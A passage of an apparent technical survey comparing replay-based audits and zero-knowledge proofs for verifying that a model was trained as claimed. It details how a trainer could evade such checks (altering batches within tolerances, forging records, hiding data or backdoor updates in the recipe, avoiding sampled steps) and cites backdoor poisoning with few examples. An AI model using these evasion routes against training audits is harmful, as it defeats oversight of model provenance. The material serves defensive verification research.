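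In the other run, described earlier, a loose tolerance led the auditor to accept a partly computed segment. The bound does not cover such cases because it assumes that every false segment fails.

A loose tolerance is an even greater problem when the trainer replaces only one batch. If the 50 steps have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the segment's total movement is about √50, or seven, step lengths. Replacing one batch shifts the end by at most about two step lengths, unless later steps enlarge the shift, so the error would be below 0.3. The tolerance for the cat-and-dog classifier varied from 0.05 to 0.84 because its GPU operations were not reproducible. An auditor could therefore sample the altered segment and still accept it. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this case. Their poisoned runs had corrupted labels throughout the dataset, which affected every segment, and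 the auditor rejected them all.

Even with a perfect test, an auditor who checks ten randomly chosen segments would find a single altered one only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

SciCheck also has a screening test that needs no replay. The trainer reports 15 or 16 statistics per step, such as the loss and the length of the gradient, and detectors compare them with statistics from the auditor's reference run. This did not help against fabrication, because the forger copied genuine statistics and added a little noise. The detectors distinguished fabricated runs from honest ones at most 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The audit takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because of the reference run. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

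In the protocol as described, the auditor also does not check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a trainer could commit to the segments of one run and submit the final model of another. Comparing the hash of each segment's end with the hash of the next segment's start, and the hash of the last segment's end with that of the submitted model, would close this gap.

### Sealed records for fine-tuning

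Xia and colleagues avoid tolerances by requiring bitwise equality. In their system, ReplayAudit, the trainer writes a record for every fine-tuning step. It contains:

- the format version, the step number, and a flag if there is a checkpoint;
- a hash of the recipe;
- hashes of the full training state before and after the step;
- the position of the batch in the data, with a proof that it belongs to the committed dataset;
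- a hash of the previous record's commitment;
- the reported loss, the length of the weight update, and the learning rate.

The last record also holds a hash of the final weights. The trainer adds a random number to each record so that others can't guess its contents, then publishes the hash of the result. After the last step, the trainer seals the chain of hashes and the rules for drawing the sample. The auditor acknowledges the seal and combines the next beacon value with the end of the chain to determine which steps to check. The working prototype leaves out the beacon and the proof of dataset membership. Instead, it draws random numbers locally after the seal and compares hashes of the batches.

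Storing the full state at every step would take too much space, so the trainer keeps a checkpoint only every g steps. To check step i, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, at step g · ⌊(i − 1)/g⌋ (the brackets mean rounding down), and replays forward. With g = 5, checking step 35 means loading the state after step 30 and replaying steps 31 to 35. After each replayed step, the auditor compares the state and the reported numbers with the record. If the chosen step comes directly after a checkpoint, as step 11 does, the auditor also replays steps 6 to 10 to verify the previous loss.

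Replaying forward gives the auditor some extra coverage, but unevenly. With one false step among 200 and ten random draws, the chance of drawing the false step itself is 5%, as before. If the false step comes first after a checkpoint, drawing any of six steps would lead the auditor to replay it, so the chance of catching it is 27%. If it comes last before the next checkpoint, only two steps would do so, and the chance is 10%. Always replaying an interval to its end would raise the chance to 27% for every position, but would require more replay.

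Xia and colleagues tested the complete process on a 100-step run with a 7-billion-parameter model. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false update length at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The ten random draws included steps 35 and 51 but not 19. The auditor accepted the first seven steps in the sample and rejected step 35, where the trainer had reported an update of length 0 and replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there, after 34 replayed steps. This shows that the process works from start to finish, but one random sample is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the auditor also rejected a step where the trainer had swapped the batch.

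Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, including loading. The trainer also has to use deterministic arithmetic throughout. Together with the recording, this lengthened training of this model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. Hashing and recording alone added less than 1%. The replay was exact for all 2,100 steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but the auditor needs the same type of processor and the same software as the trainer.

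### Drawing more often where the records look unusual

Uniform sampling does not use the records, so Xia and colleagues score each step by how far its change in loss and its update length are from the run's typical values. The auditor takes about 80% of the sample from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest from the other steps.

The tests used 200-step training runs of 7-billion-parameter models, with five faults planted in each run. A uniform random sample would need 74 steps to have a 90% chance of containing at least one fault.

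| Planted fault | Faults among the top 15%, three runs | Draws for 90%, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high | 3, 3 and 3 of 5 | 19, 19 and 19 |
| Skipped update | 0, 1 and 0 of 5 | 92, 33 and 92 |

On a 1.5-billion-parameter run, the smaller samples reduced audit time by 49% and 67% for two patterns of learning-rate faults. For skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer than with uniform sampling. Xia and colleagues chose all these sample sizes knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor would not know.

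The method would probably do little against substituted batches. In simulations that assumed a poisoned batch would stand out, Xia and colleagues reduced the number of draws needed to find one false step among 200 with 90% probability from 180 to 33. They did not test that assumption on real poisoned batches, and a batch of ordinary text is likely to produce ordinary values. The trainer also writes the records, so it could falsify them. When Xia and colleagues replaced the values at the faulty steps with smoothed ones, none of those steps remained in the high-scoring group. Replay would expose the false values, but only if the auditor drew one of those steps.

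### Comparing gradients instead of weights

The protocol in *OVIG* allows for rounding differences, so the trainer and the auditors can use different GPUs. A committee of auditors replays randomly chosen intervals, whose length is called the stride. The state that ends one interval is also the committed start of the next, so a trainer cannot combine unrelated intervals.

At the end of an interval, each committee member has the weights from the replay and the weights the trainer committed. The member computes the gradient of the loss at both sets of weights, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients entry by entry. The older test from Proof-of-Learning instead measures the distance between the two sets of weights.

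Suppose, for example, that the trainer of the one-weight network from the first section reports w = 0.8 and replay gives 0.795. The gradient is (wx − y) · x, so a shift of 0.005 in w changes it by 0.005 · x². On a check example with x = 2, the gradients differ by 0.02. In a larger network, the gradient test is likewise most sensitive to shifts in directions where the loss curves steeply, while the distance test treats all directions alike.

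The committee sorts the differences between the gradient entries by size and reads off a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. To accept the interval, every percentile must satisfy

Q_p(|g′ − g\*|) ≤ B(p)

where g′ is the gradient at the replayed weights, g\* the gradient at the committed weights, Q_p the p-th percentile, and B(p) the limit for that percentile. A second set of limits applies to the relative differences. Before training starts, the model's owner or a delegate derives the limits from honest replays on ten types of GPU and multiplies them by a safety factor of 3.

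Percentiles can reveal a change that a single distance would hide. Suppose a million gradient entries each differ by 0.000001 because of rounding. Their Euclidean distance is 0.001. If one entry differs by a further 0.0005, the distance rises by only about 12%, but the largest difference becomes about 500 times as large. However, the committee usually saves time by checking a random sample of entries, for instance 200,000 out of 24.9 million. A single unusual entry then has a 0.8% chance of being in the sample. The accompanying error analysis also leaves out roughly the top and bottom 0.5% of the distribution.

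### Results against the older distance test

*OVIG* compares the two tests using a trainer who knows the limits and tries to change 100 chosen predictions without exceeding them. In each chosen example, the model scores the correct answer only slightly above the alternative. The table gives the share of predictions that changed.

| Model and test | Stride 1 | Stride 10 | Stride 100 | Stride 2,000 |
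|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, distance | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, distance | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152, distance | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All three, gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The distance test becomes weaker as the stride grows, because errors from honest training accumulate and force the limit up. The gradient test stayed effective at every stride. Its advantage is clear, but the exact figures are uncertain. The same attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded only 86% of the time in another experiment with no audit, so the 100% figure must have come from a different setup. The attack also pushes the weights in one particular way, so its failure doesn't rule out other attacks succeeding.

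In simpler tests, the trainer changed the input data without adapting the changes to the limits. Replacing one token in Qwen3-4B's input text with a neighbouring one produced gradient differences about 700 times the limit at stride 1. Leaving out a tenth of the batch produced differences about 39,000 times the limit. These results are encouraging for detecting substituted batches, but they appear to come from 32-bit training, and differences between honest runs are much larger in bfloat16.

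Honest intervals failed less than 0.5% of the time when the limits came from the same kind of run, even without the safety factor. When the limits were calibrated on a different dataset, up to 1.1% failed even with the safety factor. At that rate, an honest trainer would have a 24% chance of failing an audit of 25 intervals.

For a run of a million steps, the recommended settings are a stride of 2,000 and an audit of 5% or 10% of the intervals. At 5%, five committee members replay 25 of the 500 intervals, which adds 14.3% to the computation for an unaudited run. The longer stride reduces storage from 90.6 tebibytes at stride 1 to 46.5 gibibytes. If only one interval is false, a 5% audit has a 5% chance of finding it, so the protocol relies on the trainer's deposit.

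False rejections raise the penalty needed to deter a trainer. Suppose the audit finds a false interval with probability p and rejects an honest run with probability f, and cheating saves no computation but brings a private benefit V if it goes undetected. Honesty is then the better choice if the penalty plus the forfeited payment exceeds V · (1 − p)/(p − f). With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, this threshold is about 21 times V, compared with 19 times if f is zero. If f is as large as p, no penalty makes honesty the better choice.

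### What the gradient test excludes

*OVIG* restricts its claims to "gradient-visible deviations", those that change the compared gradients by more than the limit. If the check example in the one-weight network has x = 0, the gradient is zero at every weight, so the test can't detect any change to the weight. A large network may likewise have directions in which shifting the weights hardly changes the gradient on the check batch. A backdoor is supposed to affect behaviour only when its trigger appears, and an ordinary check batch won't contain the trigger. A backdoor could therefore be such a shift, but none of the experiments tests this.

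Attacks on the optimizer memory are also out of scope. The procedure requires a consistency check of that memory but does not define one, and the experiments on overhead and on reusing limits used plain SGD, which has no such memory. The protocol does not protect against a corrupt committee majority or dishonestly set limits, and it does not keep the trainer's data private during an audit.

### A recorder on the trainer's machine

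Liu and Sharma replay steps during the run, while the necessary state is still in memory, so the trainer does not have to store checkpoints for the audit. A recording program on the trainer's machine does the following at every step:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer memory and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and the new hash of the optimizer memory.
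3. It combines these values with the previous record and secret material, and derives a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is at most 0.01, it replays the step from the saved state and compares the results.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one by a hash, and replaces the signing key.

The trainer cannot tell whether a step will be replayed until that step's record is fixed. The auditor, who knows the initial state, later checks the signatures, the links and the replay results. Each step must start with the same fingerprint and optimizer hash that the previous step ended with.

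One of the batch hashes covers every short window of text separately, so the auditor can use it to confirm that a given passage was or was not in the recorded data.

The program computes the fingerprint at every step, so this must take little compute. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and hashes the product. For a row of two weights and the single column (0.6, 0.8), the product is 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Changing only one of the weights always changes this value, but adding 0.8 to w₁ and subtracting 0.6 from w₂ does not.

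In general, if Q has l columns and its entries are random, a change that leaves the product unchanged must alter more than l weights in every row it touches. A trainer therefore can't hide an edit to just a few weights. Liu and Sharma, knowing Q in full, also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour while keeping its fingerprint the same. At 32-bit precision, the fingerprint still detected every altered model.

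### The soundness theorem and its assumptions

The completeness theorem states that the auditor always accepts an honest record. The soundness theorem has two parts:

- If at least m recorded steps are invalid, the auditor accepts with probability at most ε₁(m, c).
- If every recorded step is valid but the submitted final model does not belong to the record, the auditor accepts with probability at most ε₂(c).

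A step is invalid if its recorded result does not follow from the other recorded values. The configuration, c, has four parts: the share of steps replayed, the width of Q, the number of hashing rounds for the optimizer memory, and the number of weights sampled from each released checkpoint. The first limit depends on m because more invalid steps give the random replays more chances to find one.

The theorem assumes secure hashes and signatures, a trainer with limited computing power, and only one attempt per registered run. On the last point, Liu and Sharma argue that a cheating trainer would need 100 complete runs on average to escape detection at a replay rate of 1%. That average holds only if about 458 steps are false, since 0.99⁴⁵⁸ is about 1%. With fewer false steps, the trainer would need fewer runs.

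The theorem also assumes that the trainer cannot forge what the recording program does. For the proofs, Liu and Sharma have in mind a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own execution. The working version instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides secret keys inside obscured code. The trainer controls the machine that runs this code, and the assumption that they cannot extract or modify it is an engineering judgement.

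The measured overhead is for this faster version. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, spread over two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This setting is favourable because the program can copy the state while the GPUs exchange data.

### Data hidden in the recipe

A replay audit takes the recipe as given. If the declared update code adds a stored list of numbers to the weights at step 500, every replay will match, even though the numbers may come from training on undeclared data. The code could also contain undeclared examples and mix them into a batch. In either case, a search of the recorded batches would not reveal the undeclared data.

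Liu and Sharma therefore limit the recipe's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Nobody can calculate this length in general, but the actual code is always at least as long, so they measure the code after a compiler has translated it into a standard form. If the limit is much smaller than the training data or the model, most of the information in the finished weights must have come from the recorded batches or the known initial state.

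The limit excludes a hidden corpus or a complete set of weights (2.02 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up about 4 gigabytes). It is less useful against small additions. Seddik and colleagues found that a batch with about 13 poisoned examples of at most 128 tokens was often enough to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B. At 17 bits per token, those examples fit into 3.5 kilobytes. A limit small enough to exclude them would probably exclude ordinary training code as well.

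Someone who reads the code could notice a suspicious list of numbers. This is easiest if the client wrote or approved the recipe, as in ReplayAudit and *OVIG*. Liu and Sharma let the trainer keep the recipe secret and publish only its hash. If the trainer does this, the auditor can still rely on the length limit but cannot inspect the code.

### The four protocols side by side

| Protocol | What it compares | What it assumes | What it can leave undetected |
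|---|---|---|---|
| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | Weights at the end of 50-step segments, within a tolerance | Draws stay secret until the trainer has committed the whole run; the auditor is honest | A few altered segments; changes within the tolerance |
| ReplayAudit (Xia and colleagues) | Hashes of the full state and the reported numbers at every replayed step | Same type of processor and software; the auditor may see the data and states | False steps outside the replayed intervals |
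| *OVIG* | Gradients at the end of each chosen interval, percentile by percentile | Honest committee majority, honestly set limits, a trainer whom penalties deter | Shifts that barely affect the check gradients; attacks on optimizer memory; false steps in unchosen intervals |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Weight fingerprints and optimizer hashes at every step; replayed results for about 1% of steps | A recording program that the trainer cannot forge; known initial state; one attempt per run | A few false steps; data small enough to fit in the recipe |

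## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training step

An auditor who replays a training step needs the data, the weights and enough computing power to repeat it. A hospital that trains on patient records may be unable to hand over the data, and a company may not want to hand over its model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the trainer proves that they know an old state S(t), a batch d and a new state S(t+1) that match published commitments and satisfy S(t+1) = F(S(t), M, d), where M is the recipe. The auditor sees only the commitments, the recipe and the proof.

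*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) requires such proofs to be complete, to hide the secret values, and to be much quicker to check than the computation is to run. They must also be sound, meaning that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

### A step as a list of equations

The trainer first breaks the step down into additions and multiplications and writes down every intermediate result. For the one-weight network from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.1, the equations are:

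- p = w · x
- e = p − y
- g = e · x
- 10 · (w − w′) = g

In these equations, p is the prediction, e is the error, g is the gradient and w′ is the new weight. With w = 1 and the example (2, 1), p = 2, e = 1, g = 2 and w′ = 0.8. A trainer who reports w′ = 0.7 fails the check, because 10 · (1 − 0.7) is 3 and the gradient is 2. Further equations require w to match the commitment to the old state, (x, y) to match an entry in the committed dataset, and w′ to match the commitment to the new state.

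Leaving out one equation can make a zero-knowledge proof of a training step worthless. In linear regression, if the proof doesn't check that the error equals the prediction minus the label (e = p − y), the trainer could choose any error and so reach any new weight. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Sharma (2026) found and fixed this mistake in a verifier for linear regression.

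The equations use finite-field arithmetic, in which whole numbers wrap around at a large prime. The trainer must therefore convert fractions to fixed-point numbers by multiplying them by a set scale and rounding, so 0.8 becomes 800 at a scale of 1,000. For exponentials and other functions that are hard to build from additions and multiplications, the trainer needs a public table of inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair used is in the table.

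### Checking a long sum at one random point

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and every entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets the auditor check a sum without adding up the terms. Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 and claims they add up to 10. The function f(a, b) = 3 + a − 2b gives these four numbers when a and b are each 0 or 1.

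1. The trainer sends f₁(a) = f(a, 0) + f(a, 1) = 4 + 2a. The auditor checks that f₁(0) + f₁(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The auditor picks a random value for a, say 5, and notes that f₁(5) = 14. The trainer sends f₂(b) = f(5, b) = 8 − 2b, and the auditor checks that f₂(0) + f₂(1) = 8 + 6 = 14.
3. The auditor picks a random value for b, say 7, which gives f₂(7) = −6. The trainer then uses the commitment to prove that f(5, 7) really is −6.

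A trainer who claims a total of 11 has to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly has the wrong value at the auditor's random point, and the trainer has to justify that wrong value in the next round. The auditor finds the error when checking the final value against the commitment. A sum of 2²⁸ terms, about 268 million, takes 28 rounds. The version described here leaks partial sums, so a zero-knowledge system also masks the messages with random values.

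For a sum of 2²⁸ products, the cheater's chance of success is at most 56 divided by the size of the field, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a 61-bit field. A hash of the earlier messages usually replaces the auditor's random choices, so the trainer can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it. The trainer can then make many attempts to cheat in private, which is why many systems use fields of about 255 bits.

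### Verifiable Fine-Tuning, stage by stage

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply these tools to LoRA fine-tuning. Their protocol has five stages.

1. Commit. The trainer publishes a hash of the initial model, the top hash of a Merkle tree over the dataset, and a hash of the recipe. Each entry in the tree covers an example together with its source, licence and preprocessing.
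2. Sample. In public mode, a shared seed determines the batches, so the auditor can work out which examples belong to each step. In private mode, the trainer hides the choice and proves only that every example is in the committed dataset. The trainer can also prove that the batches respect quotas, such as a maximum number of medical examples per epoch.
3. Prove the update. The equations cover the forward pass, the backward pass and AdamW, including both of its running averages.
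4. Combine the proofs.
5. Verify. The auditor checks one final proof against the published hashes.

The private mode gives weaker evidence about the batch. It uses a secret seed, and Akgül and colleagues do not describe a commitment that would stop the trainer from trying several seeds and keeping a convenient one.

The trainer can combine proofs because checking a proof is itself a computation that can be proved. Given one proof for the step from state 0 to state 1 and another for the step from state 1 to state 2, the trainer proves that both are valid and that the first ends where the second starts. This produces a single proof covering both steps. Repeating this in pairs reduces 10,000 proofs to one in 14 rounds. According to Akgül and colleagues' figures, 10,000 separate proofs would occupy 2.2 GB and take 76 seconds to check, while the combined proof occupies 2.6 MB and takes 0.13 seconds.

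### What the approximation bounds allow

The proof shows only that the trainer followed the recipe "up to approved approximation bounds". One bound limits the error in softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, and the other limits rounding error in fixed-point arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues add the two bounds and let each coordinate of the update equation deviate by up to the total.

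Their default softmax bound is 0.003. In one step, AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which they do not report. Seddik and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, and a tolerance of 0.003 would be 60 times as large as that step. Read literally, the bound also covers the updated weights, so a state in which no weight had moved would pass, as would the result of almost any other batch. They may have meant the bound to apply only to the softmax outputs. That would be much stricter, but even a small error in those outputs can reverse the direction in which AdamW moves a weight whose gradient is close to zero.

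The default number format may also be too coarse for AdamW. It has 14 binary digits after the point, so neighbouring numbers are 0.000061 apart. Under the reported settings, AdamW's average of squared gradients on the first step is 5% of each squared entry, which rounds to zero unless the entry's magnitude is at least 0.025. The trainer also clips the gradient to a length of 1, so at most 1,638 entries can be that large. A single LoRA adapter of rank 8 on a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix already has 32,768 trainable weights. For nearly all of them, AdamW would be dividing by zero, because the 10⁻⁸ it adds to prevent this also rounds to zero. The system would need a finer scale for the optimizer memory, which the paper does not describe.

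Proving a step reportedly takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with 2,048 tokens per example. The final proof is 4.1 MB and takes 0.18 seconds to check. Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its size, so readers can't tell how large a model these figures apply to. Other numbers conflict. An epoch of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 has 3,125 steps, but the results refer to epochs of 10,000 steps. If the listed quotas cover the whole epoch, they allow only 15,600 examples, or 244 steps. The protocol's design is useful, but these results are poor evidence of the resources it needs.

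### Proving that the trainer added noise

Some trainers promise differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient, averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a trainer has a motive to skip it.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof for every such step. The proof must show that the examples belong to the committed dataset, that the trainer calculated, clipped and averaged their gradients correctly, that the noise came from the right distribution, and that the update used that noise. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so the final proof stays at about 4 KB however long the run is.

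It is difficult to prove that noise was drawn fairly because a trainer can try many random seeds and keep one that produces little noise. In VeriDP, the trainer commits to a secret number k, then combines k with a hash of that commitment, the step number and the dataset's commitment to get the seed. The trainer can't change the seed after committing to k, but can calculate the seeds for many values of k before publishing a commitment. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge a remaining risk and suggest adding public randomness, which works if nobody knows it until the trainer has committed to k.

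Their software generates four proofs per batch, for clipping, averaging, adding noise and updating the weights. This list omits the gradient calculation, which connects the batch to the new weights, so the measured times may leave out an essential part of the proof. The protocol also checks that examples belong to the dataset but gives no rule for which examples go into which batch. The small-field problem may apply too. The paper gives a 255-bit field for the experiments but describes 61 bits as the software's default, which the authors say may be too few for some uses.

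### The price of a proof

Garg and co-authors introduced zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023. According to Liang and colleagues, early practical protocols were largely restricted to models such as logistic regression. Kaizen, from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of the image classifier VGG-11. Liu and Sharma report that a system by Sun and co-authors takes under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

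*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews newer systems. Among those it lists with proofs of individual training steps, VeriLoRA handles the largest models. It covers LoRA fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Proving time per step | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and co-authors | 10 million parameters | under 1 s | – |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | about 15 min | – |
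| Sharma | Linear and logistic regression, up to 23 features | about 3 s | about 80 KB |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | 0.1, 0.4 and 11.2 million parameters | 2.7, 11 and 258 s | about 4 KB for the run |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 s | 220 to 236 KB |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters, LoRA | 122 to 249 s | – |

The rows are not directly comparable because the batch sizes, hardware and security levels differ. The VeriDP times are for a single processor core, apparently with batches of 32 images. At that speed, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with the largest network would take nearly five days.

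VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the training steps, not counting 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. Among the reasons Xia and colleagues give are that AI processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs need numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and that the trainer has to account for every intermediate value. The proof for one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion parameters requires 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

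If the same factor applied to ordinary training, proving OPEN-1B's run, which would have taken about four days in PyTorch, would take the same cluster 11 years. The trainer could instead commit to all the states and prove only the steps that the auditor draws. Proving 1% of the steps would still take about ten times as much computation as training.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving a finished model's performance instead of its training. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts that text. Based on separate measurements of the main operations, they estimate that generating the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. The proof can show that the model has a claimed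 ability, but not which batches the trainer used.

### Stronger soundness, same statement

Proving every step removes the main weakness of sampling, which is that the auditor can miss a false claim by not selecting the step it concerns. A false claim about even one step among millions breaks an equation, and the auditor rejects the run. This holds against any trainer with feasible computing power, including one whom penalties would not deter, provided that the commitments are secure and the equations are complete. Differences between the trainer's and the auditor's processors also do not matter, because the auditor does not repeat the step.

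A proof can still allow some tolerance. In the method of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, the trainer uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and then proves that the results are consistent with fixed-point values. Any difference the equations permit between the two has the same effect as ε in a replay test.

A proof does not rule out a colliding batch, such as (1, −1) instead of (2, 1) in the one-weight network, so the trainer still has to commit to the batches and their order before training.

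A proof also does not show that the data are correctly labeled. A trainer can commit to stolen records under the name of a licensed dataset and still produce a valid proof. Sharma considers a bank that suspects a company of training on its customer records but cannot legally show those records to an auditor. In the proposed protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its records before training. The trainer later proves, for each training example, whether it is one of the bank's records, which adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per example.

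The comparison with the bank's records finds only exact copies. The protocol also uses one commitment for the training proof and another for the comparison, and nothing yet forces the trainer to put the same data into both. Sharma leaves this problem to future work.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system for answering other questions about hidden data. The trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can then request further calculations on the committed data and weights, but they have to know which ones to ask for.
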